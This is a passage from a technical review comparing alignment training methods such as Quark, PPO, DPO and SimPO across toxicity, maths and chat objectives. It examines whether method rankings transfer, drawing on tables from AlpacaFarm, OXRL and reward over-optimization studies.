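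Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large with both methods. Perspective API supplied the reward for the toxicity task, and a sentiment classifier supplied it for making text more positive or more negative. The models wrote 25 continuations for each test prompt. Average maximum toxicity is the score of the most toxic continuation for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, GPT-2 XL, so a lower value suggests more fluent writing.

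| Measure | Before training | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average maximum toxicity, prompts like those in training (lower is better) | 0.527 | 0.218 | 0.196 |
| Average maximum toxicity, story-writing prompts (lower is better) | 0.572 | 0.234 | 0.193 |
| Positive continuations of negative prompts (higher is better) | 0.00% | 43.13% | 46.55% |
| Positive continuations of positive prompts, after training for negative text (lower is better) | 99.08% | 32.22% | 27.50% |
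| Perplexity after toxicity training | 11.31 | 14.27 | 12.47 |
| Perplexity after training for positive text | 11.42 | 15.16 | 14.54 |

Quark had the best result in every row, by a modest margin. On prompts like those in training, Quark produced at least one toxic continuation for 3.5% of prompts and PPO for 4.4%. With 10,000 test prompts, that gap is about three standard errors, so the choice of prompts does not explain it. Differences between training runs might explain it, since Lu and colleagues gave no error bars and said that repeated runs would have cost too much. Their appendix also describes a search over Quark's settings (the number of bins, the KL weight and how often to sample) but none over PPO's.

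Three human raters then compared each pair of outputs. The figures are the shares of comparisons each method won, and neither won the rest.

| What people judged | Quark | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Less toxic, prompts like those in training | 12% | 12% |
| Less toxic, story-writing prompts | 15% | 8% |
| More positive | 16% | 6% |
| More negative | 37% | 21% |
| More fluent, prompts like those in toxicity training | 28% | 18% |
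| More fluent, story-writing prompts | 32% | 20% |

People ranked the two methods in the same order as the classifiers did, except for the tie in the first row. The lead on story-writing prompts is only about two standard errors, assuming 200 comparisons per method pair, the most the study's design allows. The tie fits Welbl and colleagues' doubt about scores near zero, because both models were by then so rarely toxic that raters saw no difference in three out of four comparisons. In all these tests, though, people judged the outputs against the same goal as the classifiers did.

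A different method did better when the objective was to reduce repetition. Lu and colleagues did not run PPO on this objective, but they compared Quark with unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of tokens that would repeat earlier text. Repeats made up 30.6% of 3-grams with Quark and 13.4% with unlikelihood training, compared with 65.2% for the model before either treatment. People also rated the overall quality of the unlikelihood outputs slightly higher, at 3.00 out of 5 against 2.77. Lu and colleagues did not find this surprising, because the unlikelihood loss penalizes repetition directly, while Quark uses only a score for the finished text. Combining the two methods worked best, with 12.1% repeats and a rating of 3.87.

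### The same method on instructions

Lu and colleagues left rewards based on human preferences to future work. AlpacaFarm tested such rewards with a reward model trained on simulated comparisons, and simulated judges scored the results. The win rates have standard errors of 1.6 to 1.8 points.

| Method | Simulated win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% |
| DPO | 46.8% |
| SFT model (starting point) | 36.7% |
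| Supervised training on preferred answers | 36.6% |
| Quark | 35.6% |
| Binary reward conditioning | 32.4% |

PPO's lead over Quark is more than four standard errors. Quark and the SFT model are too close to separate, so Quark probably neither helped nor did much harm. Plain binary reward conditioning scored 4.3 points below the SFT model, or nearly two standard errors. Even if Quark and PPO had really been level on toxicity, a developer could not have predicted an 11-point gap on instructions from that result.

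However, the goal was not the only thing that changed; Quark itself did too. Dubois and colleagues trained only on the best bin and discarded old samples after each round instead of letting the pool grow. Lu and colleagues had already tried training on the best bin alone for toxicity. It cut average maximum toxicity from 0.194 to 0.115 on their validation prompts, but perplexity rose from 12.72 to 21.92, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Less fluent and less varied text could be acceptable when the only aim is to avoid toxicity, but an assistant with dull, repetitive answers will lose comparisons.

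The change of variant is still an incomplete explanation. Dubois and colleagues reported that the best-bin variant outperformed the version with all bins in their preliminary tests, so the original might have done no better on instructions. They also found, on a simple sentiment task, that a stronger KL penalty could make up for any loss of fluency. But their own Quark result casts doubt on whether findings from such a task carry over to instructions. An extra term that rewards varied output, which they attributed to the original Quark, did not help on instructions, and even small amounts of it badly damaged fluency.

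A learned reward could explain part of the gap. Perspective scored the toxicity models in both training and testing, so any increase in the reward was an improvement by definition. In AlpacaFarm, Quark's reward rose during training, but its win rate did not rise with it. However, PPO also trained on a learned reward and gained ten points over the SFT model, so a faulty reward model can explain the result only if it hurts Quark more than PPO.

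Tuning effort seems to have favoured a different method in each study. Dubois and colleagues adjusted PPO's settings for stability and speed, and chose the KL weight separately for simulated and human data. They also started PPO's additional network from the reward model, which raised the reward much more than starting from the SFT model. They described fewer trials for Quark, and its peak learning rate was less than a third of PPO's over the same 390 steps. They also used LLaMA 7B as the starting model, whereas the other study used GPT-2 Large.

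In AlpacaFarm, human judges evaluated neither reward-conditioning method, because both had done poorly in development. The closest human evidence comes from supervised training on the preferred answers, which matched the SFT model in simulation. With human training data and human judges, it won 37.9% of comparisons, while the SFT model won 44.3%. The simulation overrated this simple method, so the result gives no reason to think that people would have rated Quark more highly than the simulation did. They might have, though, so the reversal is established only between classifier scores and simulated preferences.

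The original Quark did at least as well as PPO at reducing toxicity, but an altered version did much worse than PPO at following instructions. This shows that the toxicity result was an unreliable basis for choosing a method. It does not establish that the change of objective caused the reversal, because no team ran the same two implementations from the same starting model on both objectives.

### Reward conditioning during pretraining

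Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) made a better-controlled comparison in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applying feedback during pretraining instead of afterwards. They trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch, each on 3.32 billion tokens, for three goals. The first was to avoid toxic text, as scored by a classifier. The second was to avoid personal data, which a program counted by matching patterns such as email addresses and by recognizing names. The third was to write Python code that follows the official style guide, with a program counting violations.

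Conditional training, a form of reward conditioning, puts a good or bad marker before each sentence or line of code, depending on whether its score passes a threshold. The alternatives were ordinary pretraining, filtering out low-scoring documents, unlikelihood training on low-scoring passages, and two methods that give high-scoring passages more weight (RWR and the related AWR).

Conditional training cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. For all three goals, no other method beat it on both the target score and closeness to GPT-3's output, a rough measure of general ability. It was the only method for which this held on all three. Korbak and colleagues also tried fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty, but left it out because it could not compete with supervised fine-tuning. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that reward conditioning can beat reinforcement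 learning on automatic scores. However, as in AlpacaFarm, every score in this study came from a program or a model, and here the evaluation used the same scorers that had supplied the training signal.

The rest of the order varied with the objective. Filtering gave the best style score for code, ahead of conditional training, but it greatly reduced general ability. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but only slightly reduced leaks of personal data and style violations. The contrast was sharper when Korbak and colleagues used another language model to search for prompts that drew out bad behaviour. Over ten rounds, they kept the prompts that produced the worst outputs and had the model write similar ones. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method against toxicity but the least robust against leaks of personal data, where it did worse than ordinary pretraining.

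This reversal is better evidence for the view than Quark's, because the architecture, amount of training and source of documents were the same for both goals, and the team trained and tuned each method separately for each goal. Both goals are narrow, so the result is not direct evidence about human preferences. But if the order can reverse between two automatic scores, there is no general reason to expect an exact test to predict the order on a much broader goal.

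When Korbak and colleagues trained models for code style, filtering, RWR and AWR all equalled or beat conditional training on programming problems where tests check whether the code works. Because the models were trained for style, this did not test whether rankings transfer, but it does show that the best method for improving style need not produce the most useful code.

Three features of Korbak and colleagues' set-up may explain why conditioning did so much better there than in AlpacaFarm. First, they labelled more text, since AlpacaFarm's plain version learned from only 10,000 pairs. For personal data, they reached a score of 0.0013 with markers throughout pretraining and 0.0018 when they added feedback only for the second half. Second, they labelled single sentences or lines, which they found much more effective than labelling whole documents, whereas AlpacaFarm labelled whole answers.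 Third, their markers in pretraining stood for a fixed level of quality. In AlpacaFarm, "good" meant only that an answer had beaten one other answer, so a poor answer could be labelled good and an excellent one bad.

### Reward conditioning on broader goals

Later work supports the reversal for plain reward conditioning but weakens it for the wider family of methods. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) helps show where the plain version falls short. It proves that ideal conditioning on good feedback multiplies each answer's old probability by its chance of earning such feedback, up to a constant for each prompt. The result depends heavily on how reliable the labels are.

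Suppose a model can give two answers and starts with equal odds. With AlpacaFarm's label noise, the better answer gets the good label at most 75% of the time, so a model conditioned on that label would give the better answer at most three times as often as the worse one. DPO with β at 0.1, as in AlpacaFarm, has its optimum at odds of 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. With a toxicity classifier and a fixed threshold, the same text always gets the same label, so ideal conditioning removes the bad text completely. The three-to-one limit applies more to binary reward conditioning than to Quark, which repeats the process and sorts texts by scores from a reward model that can average out some of the noise.

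Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, kept the labels and replaced the supervised training with DPO. Each answer in their data had a quality score from 1 to 10. Take a pair scored 9 and 8. They turned it into two training examples, one in which the prompt asks for a 9 and the first answer wins, and one in which it asks for an 8 and the second wins. At use, the prompt asks for a 10. The results are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with an LLM judge:

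| Starting model | Before training | DPO | DPO with score labels | The same, on half the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 20.93% | 21.46% | 31.17% | 29.56% |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 49.20% | 50.70% | 59.27% | 53.12% |

Relabelling doubles the number of pairs, so the last column shows the results with half the prompts, which gives the same number of pairs as ordinary DPO. The labels still helped. Asking the ordinary DPO version of Qwen for a 10 raised its win rate only to 24.44%, so the wording of the prompt does not explain the gain either. Reward conditioning can therefore be useful on a broad goal when combined with a stronger training method.

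Supervised conditioning did much worse in the same study. A model trained with OpenChat's method, which labels examples by their source, had a win rate of 17.48%, against 53.70% for SimPO, a relative of DPO. Both started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but SimPO learned from that model's own ranked answers, so the data may explain much of the gap. Zhang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using the same collection of answers for their method and for SteerLM and DPA, two supervised methods that condition on scores. Their own method again had the highest win rate. AlpacaFarm's poor result for plain conditioning therefore seems not to be due to tuning alone, although the judges here were also language models.

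Luo and colleagues replaced the label with a written critique. The model first learns to produce answers that fit any given critique, including mixed ones such as "correct but redundant". It then writes answers under a favourable critique, receives new feedback and trains on that, much as Quark does with its top label. In pilot experiments this matched or beat GRPO and a method that fine-tunes only on answers that pass a filter. But people and models can write incorrect critiques, and the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained this way may learn to follow critiques indiscriminately.

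*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) comes closest to testing Quark directly on both kinds of goal. It replaced Quark's numbered bin labels with short phrases. On toxicity, the phrases lowered the score from Quark's 0.148 to 0.082, and the new version also beat PPO. On summarization, a broader goal, the phrases again improved on numbered bins, and the new version needed fewer training steps than PPO to reach similar accuracy. Both versions were less prone than PPO to write very long summaries. If the improved version only matched PPO, Quark itself probably did somewhat worse. Quark would then have led PPO on toxicity but trailed it on summarization, as the AlpacaFarm result suggests, though nothing here suggests a drop as large as 11 points.

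## The view that there is rarely a stable order to transfer

Some researchers doubt that most published rankings of alignment algorithms are stable enough to transfer. Suppose a paper reports that a new method beats DPO by three points. Another random seed, a wider search over DPO's settings, a larger model or a more lenient way of reading the answers might have removed or reversed the gap. In that case, a researcher who finds a different order on human preferences has learned little about them, because repeating the comparison on the original objective could have changed the order too.

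There is a precedent in image generation. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared variants of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. It found that most variants could reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts.

### Eight methods at four model sizes

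*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) provides the broadest evidence for this view in alignment, drawn from about 240 training runs. Li built a software framework, OXRL, in which 51 algorithms share the same code for loading models, feeding in data and scoring. The main comparison covered SFT, four offline preference methods (DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO) and three online relatives of GRPO. Unlike DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad.

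Every run started from a Qwen 2.5 Instruct model and used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. SFT trained the model on the dataset's solutions, and the offline preference methods trained it on its own answers. A program checked the final answers, so the objective was exact. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each model size, in billions of parameters. A dash means Li did not run the method at that size. SGRPO was the best of the three online methods.

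| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

Five methods have results at both 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and their rankings at the two sizes have a Spearman correlation of −0.9 on the same objective. SimPO rose from last place, with 38.7%, to first, with 85.8%, while SFT fell from second to last. Li points out that an earlier comparison of 17 algorithms by researchers at Google used models of only one size, so it could not have shown rankings changing with size.

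### SimPO and its settings

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, changed DPO in two ways. They replaced its comparison with the starting model by the answer's average log-probability per token, and they added a margin γ by which the preferred answer has to win:

loss = −log σ( β × a(preferred) − β × a(rejected) − γ )

where a is that average. Averaging matters because a sum over tokens is lower for longer answers. When Meng and colleagues used the sum instead, the model compensated by writing long, repetitive text. Since the starting model no longer appears in the formula, nothing in the loss explicitly keeps the trained model close to it.

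The ratio γ/β sets the lead per token that the preferred answer must have over the rejected one. Meng and colleagues used a β of 2 and a γ of 1 for one of their Llama models, which requires a lead of 0.5. At that lead, the preferred answer's tokens are, on average, about 1.6 times as likely as the rejected answer's. Li used a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5, which requires a lead of 5, or tokens about 148 times as likely.

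The smaller β also changes how much each pair affects training. As the lead grows from 0 to 1, a pair's weight in each update falls from 0.73 to 0.27 with the Llama settings, but only from 0.62 to 0.60 with Li's. OXRL's SimPO therefore gave almost as much weight to pairs it already ordered correctly. Li describes the settings of the DPO variants as published defaults, but SimPO's are far from the published values (a β of 2.0 to 2.5). These settings may have contributed to SimPO's poor results on small models, but they can't alone explain its rise at 7 billion parameters, where the settings were the same.

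SimPO is also hard to tune. *ξ-DPO* (2026) examines why SimPO's β and γ are difficult to choose, and replaces them with a single setting computed from the distribution of reward gaps before training.

### How much of the reversal survives

The scores above are strict: an answer counts only if the model writes it in the required form. Li also reports flexible scores, which accept a correct number in other forms. At 7 billion parameters the choice between the two decides which method wins:

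| Method, 7B | Strict score | Flexible score |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |

With flexible scoring, SimPO drops to fourth of five and DPO leads. Flexible scoring also raises the correlation between the rankings at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters from −0.9 to −0.3. Li acknowledges that answer format contributes to the reversal, and suggests that methods without a reference model learn formatting more easily. SimPO's strict score may exceed its flexible one because the model sometimes kept writing after its answer and added other numbers.

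Format also explains the strange results at 3 billion parameters. The starting model scored 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under flexible scoring. In Li's original runs, SFT raised the strict score to 18.0% but cut the flexible score to 44.3%, and DPO had a similar effect. A researcher with only the strict scores would conclude that both methods had improved the model's maths.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) has the same problem as OXRL. It describes a model trained to reason in Greek that left out the requested answer line 70% of the time, and still did so 26% of the time after extra training on the format.

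The second weakness is the handling of random seeds, which determine chance events in training, such as the order of the examples. Because of a software fault, OXRL never passed the seed to the component that shuffles the data, so repeated runs of most offline methods produced identical results. Li found and fixed the fault, then repeated the experiments at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but not at 7 billion. At 1.5 billion, SimPO had scored 43.4% in the faulty runs, and after the fix it scored 36.9%, 38.1% and 41.1% with three different seeds. At 3 billion, DPO scored 16.5% with one seed and 12.4% with another.

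SimPO's two-point lead over DPO at 7 billion parameters therefore comes from effectively one run of each. The limited number of test problems alone gives that difference a standard error of about 1.4 points. Even with strict scoring, the study does not establish which was better.

Unlike the main runs at smaller sizes, the 7B runs also used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. To check whether this caused the reversal, Li ran three methods at 3 billion parameters with both LoRA and full training. The differences were small, and SimPO scored 6.9% either way, so Li attributes the reversal to model size. But the strict scores at 3 billion parameters mostly reflected format failures, so they provide little evidence about how LoRA affects a model's ability to solve problems. Li did not run full training at 7 billion parameters for comparison.

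The reversal between SFT and DPO is more convincing. At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT led by 5.3 points, averaged over three genuine seeds. At 7 billion, DPO led by 7.4 points on strict scoring and 4.7 on flexible scoring, and both gaps are more than three times the standard error due to the choice of problems. LoRA or an unlucky run could still explain the reversal, and the two methods were trained on different data. But this is reasonable evidence that an exact test on a small model can give the wrong order for the same objective on a larger one.

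Li reports another reversal, on the harder MATH test, where SimPO rose from fifth to second and SGRPO fell from first to fourth. All five methods scored between 26.5% and 27.0%, a spread of 0.54 points. With 5,000 problems, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is larger than that spread, so the new order is noise. Li also reused the models trained on GSM8K, so this tested whether trained models transfer, not whether rankings do.

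### Chance in scoring

Chance affects evaluation as well as training. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, scored nine finished models 20 times each on three maths tests, changing only the random seed used to sample answers. Scores on the smaller tests had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. One of them, AIME 2024, has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are, moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computers moved them by up to 8.

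Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-evaluated published methods under equal conditions. Several of the small models they tested had been made by applying reinforcement learning to a distilled reasoning model, which is one trained on a stronger model's solutions. The gains reported for these models fell within the range of scores that the distilled model produced with different seeds. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on small tests. This noise affects OXRL less than the variation between training runs does, because GSM8K is much larger and Li avoided sampling noise by always taking the most likely next token.

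Training seeds can matter in larger models too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in the seed. The variation between them exceeded the effect of any change the researchers made to the data or training recipe. Yet all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, at similar lengths. How much the seed matters therefore depends on the objective, because a program that scored the language of the reasoning would have given all three runs the same result.

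### Twenty variants of DPO

OXRL's second experiment compared plain DPO with 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds each. With so many comparisons, some variants will seem better by luck. A common threshold for significance accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test. Over 19 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 62%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a variant here needed a p-value below 0.05/19, or 0.0026, to count as different from DPO. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two methods are really equal.)

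No variant beat DPO by this standard. DPO averaged 49.8%, and the highest score was 53.9%, from ORPO, which normally combines supervised and preference training in a single loss. ORPO's p-value of 0.013 was significant before correction but not after. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it scored lower, at 38.2%. Li interprets the apparent gains over DPO as noise and the losses as real.

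This does not show that the variants are equal. With five runs of each method and a typical standard deviation of about 2.2 points, a variant would have to lead DPO by roughly six points to pass the corrected threshold. The test would usually miss a real advantage of three or four points, which many researchers would consider a success. This much variation between runs is incompatible with Li's statement that the design could reliably detect differences of one point.

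The seed fault casts further doubt on the test. Li reports that 12 of the 20 methods finished with identical training losses on all five seeds, which is hard to reconcile with the variation in their accuracy. The standard deviations may therefore not measure the effect of training seeds, although the significance test assumes they do.

Li estimates the effect of the loss function at about one point, compared with about 50 for model size. The estimate leaves out the losses that failed. Two of the three GRPO relatives scored 39.6% and 5.2% at 1.5 billion parameters after one round of training, far below SGRPO's 58.0%. Changing the loss can therefore do great harm, even if it seldom brings a clear improvement.

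Other researchers have found it hard to improve on DPO. Meng and colleagues tuned DPO and seven other rivals to SimPO, and found that many of DPO's variants had no advantage over DPO itself. In preliminary tests on writing product reviews, *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) found that IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO did not consistently outperform plain DPO, and in several cases did noticeably worse.

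### What separates methods after equal tuning

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned eight offline methods separately for each task, whereas Li gave each method one group of settings. They ran the same SFT stage before every method and usually tried at least six values of β with several learning rates.

They divided the methods by how the loss treats a pair. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. A pointwise loss pushes the first score up and the second down separately. In the simplest versions, with r as the model's score for an answer,

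pairwise loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

pointwise loss = −log σ( r(preferred) ) − log σ( −r(rejected) )

Suppose the two answers have scores of 3 and 1. Lowering both scores by 2 leaves the pairwise loss at 0.13 but cuts the pointwise loss from 1.36 to 0.63, although the model separates the answers no better. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise methods waste some of the model's capacity on such shifts, leaving less for pairs that are hard to order.

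The table shows their results on three tasks. For summarisation, a GPT-4 model judged summaries of Reddit posts against reference summaries. The chat column gives ArenaHard scores, and the maths column gives the average score on six tests with checkable answers.

| Method | Loss | Summaries, 3B: win rate | Chat, 8B: win rate | Maths, 14B: % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
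| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

On chat and on maths, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, so a perfect split in the predicted direction would occur by chance with probability 1/70, or 0.014. The same split appeared on chat with Mistral 7B, a model from a different family. Although the paper calls the differences between methods "a blur", its results are good evidence that the advantage of pairwise methods holds for both an exact objective and a fuzzy one, at least when a language model judges the fuzzy one.

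The order of the four pairwise methods did not hold between chat and maths. SimPO came first on chat and last on maths, and DPO did the reverse. Part of the chat ranking is uncertain because the scores have confidence intervals of about two points either way. The two tasks also used different starting models.

Even the split between pairwise and pointwise methods disappeared on some tasks. On summaries, seven of the eight methods were within 2.4 points of each other, and a pointwise method had the highest score. The two groups were also hard to tell apart on chat with a 3-billion-parameter model and on maths with a 7-billion-parameter one. Gorbatovski and colleagues propose that the two types differ only at intermediate difficulty, because a pointwise method has more capacity than it needs on an easy task, and neither type can do much about the difficult pairs on a very hard one. If they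 are right, an exact objective that almost any method can satisfy will not show a difference that matters on chat.

Tuning often mattered more than the choice of method. As originally published, ORPO and ASFT skip the separate SFT stage and have no β. The original ORPO had a length-corrected win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Starting from an SFT model and dropping the supervised part of the loss raised it to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%. Adding and tuning β raised ASFT's win rate by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 43.4 points on summaries, where it was about 44% without this change.

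The best settings also changed with the task. DPO's best β was 0.05 for summaries and for maths with the 14B model, but 0.003 for chat with the 8B model. A researcher who tuned DPO on an exact objective and kept the same β for chat could weaken it enough to reverse the ranking. To test whether a ranking transfers, researchers need to retune each method on the second objective.

Incomplete tuning may also have exaggerated SimPO's original advantage. Meng and colleagues warned that earlier papers had probably underestimated the importance of tuning, and they tuned every rival method, but the smallest β they tried for DPO was 0.01. SimPO beat DPO by 7.5 points on ArenaHard with a Llama 3 8B base model. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched more DPO settings with the closely related Llama 3.1 8B and found a gap of 2.5 points, with overlapping confidence intervals.

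Their maths results also contradict OXRL's ranking at 7 billion parameters, where SimPO came first on GSM8K. On the same test, their tuned SimPO scored 78.9%, the lowest of the eight methods, against 83.0% for DPO. Their best β for SimPO was 20, 200 times Li's value. Both studies used 7B models from the Qwen 2.5 family, but the training data and starting versions differed.

### Differences that recur

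The usual reply is that larger differences between classes of method do recur. For example, Lanchantin and colleagues found that online training, which uses fresh answers, beat offline training on both maths and chat. By contrast, changing the online DPO loss made no substantial difference in their smaller experiments on maths, whether they added a supervised term, averaged the loss over every pairing of a correct with an incorrect answer, or combined it with the GRPO loss.

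OXRL partly supports this view. At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points, far more than the variation between seeds. At 0.5 billion, DPO scored 34.0% and SGRPO 32.5%, a gap within the sampling error of the test set. Li explains that an online method learns from correct answers the model generates, so the model must already solve enough problems. Even a large difference between classes of algorithm can therefore disappear if the starting model is too weak. OXRL has no online results at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether the difference grows at those sizes.

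The view is most convincing for small changes to a loss. If two variants of DPO differ by two points on an exact objective, they will most likely nearly tie on human preferences too, or the winner will depend on how carefully each was tuned. The view is much less convincing for comparisons of online with offline training, or of pairwise with pointwise losses. In each of these, the same kind of method has done better on both maths and chat when the model was capable enough for the difference to show.

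## Do synthetic judges make the mistakes people make?

For the differences between methods that appeared on both maths and chat, such as the lead of online over offline training, the chat scores came from language models. Those scores are evidence about human preferences only if they rank methods the way people would. A language model can do this without agreeing with people on every answer, but it may need to be about as inconsistent as they are. Many methods learn from a reward model fitted to an annotator's choices, and noisier choices produce a worse reward model. A poor reward model harms some methods more than others, so an annotator that is more consistent than people can put the wrong method first.

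### Gold reward models

Measuring over-optimization requires the true score of a model's answers at many points in training, which takes far more human judgements than most teams can afford. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The team trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then maximized a proxy's score with best-of-n or PPO and tracked the gold score, which was not used in the optimization.

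The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

PPO: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β the strength of over-optimization. Their values depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-n, the divergence follows from the number of samples:

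KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. Best-of-16 then has a gold score of 0.99. The score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 samples and falls to 1.16 by 60,000. If β doubles to 0.4, the score peaks at only 0.63, with about 12 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size barely beat chance.

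PPO moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing the two. When the team plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, best-of-n was ahead at first, but PPO reached a higher peak. So even with a fixed gold model, which of two methods ranks higher can depend on how far the experimenter optimizes them.

The PPO formula also describes methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a simpler quadratic curve.

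Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and added the amount of preference data to the formula. They found that

gain ≈ constant × √( the smaller of log M and K )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Moving further from the starting model stops paying once K exceeds roughly log M. Data has a weak effect as well, since going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 12%. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results, with and without label noise. It implies that a method which moves the model a long way may gain nothing over a cautious one when comparisons are scarce, yet beat it when they are plentiful.

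Gao and colleagues warned that results from their synthetic setting might not transfer to real ones, partly because reward models may be correlated. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate long answers, a method that makes answers longer raises both scores, and the experiment records an improvement. The design also leaves out any gap between what annotators choose and what they want. Finally, the gold model lacks the inconsistency common in human judgments.

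### AlpacaFarm's simulated crowd

AlpacaFarm, from 2023, is still one of the few experiments that trained the same methods once on simulated choices and once on human ones. Dubois and colleagues simulated 13 annotators with OpenAI models, using GPT-4 for five, ChatGPT for four and Davinci003 for four. The annotators had different prompts and worked examples, and the team told one to prefer long answers and another short ones. The team also replaced half of the training labels with coin tosses in order to reverse a quarter of all the labels. They left out the coin tosses when the simulated annotators scored the finished models.

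On the human side, 16 crowdworkers supplied the training choices and judged the results. These are the win rates for the models that the team trained or built:

| Method | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
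| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |

Binary FeedME is supervised training on the preferred answer of each pair. The two SFT models learned from example answers alone, so their win rates differ only because the judges differ.

The published table also has both figures for four systems the team did not train: GPT-4, ChatGPT, Davinci001 and an untuned LLaMA. When these are included, PPO and ChatGPT swap places between the two rankings, as the two SFT models do. The squared rank differences over the ten systems sum to 4, which gives the reported correlation of 0.98 (1 − 24/990).

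Only four of the team's own six models learned from feedback, so only these four bear on whether rankings transfer. PPO, best-of-1024, expert iteration and Binary FeedME came in the same order in the simulation and in the human test, which two unrelated rankings would do one time in 24. The gaps between neighbours in the human ranking are 4.4, 5.0 and 7.8 points, or about 1.8, 2 and 3 standard errors. This is good evidence for the broad order, although the simulation barely separated PPO from best-of-1024. DPO, Quark and binary reward conditioning had no human test.

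The simulated judges made a mistake that people did not share when they preferred ChatGPT to PPO by 14.6 points. People preferred PPO by 2.2 points. Dubois and colleagues found that simulated annotators favour outputs from the model they run on, and four of the 13 simulated annotators ran on ChatGPT. This bias may explain part of the difference. It should matter less when every method starts from the same LLaMA model, as the four feedback methods did.

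People and simulated annotators were much closer on style. People chose the longer answer 62% of the time, and simulated annotators 64%. When only one answer contained a list, people preferred it 69% of the time, and simulated annotators 63%. A method that wins by writing long answers with lists would therefore gain in both halves of the experiment.

The settings transferred less well than the ranking of the algorithms. PPO's KL penalty had a weight of 0.002 on simulated labels and 0.02 on human ones, partly because reward models fitted to different labels give scores on different scales. A team that used the simulated setting on human data would have set the weight to a tenth of what it should have been, and might have found a different ranking.

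### A more accurate annotator with the wrong order

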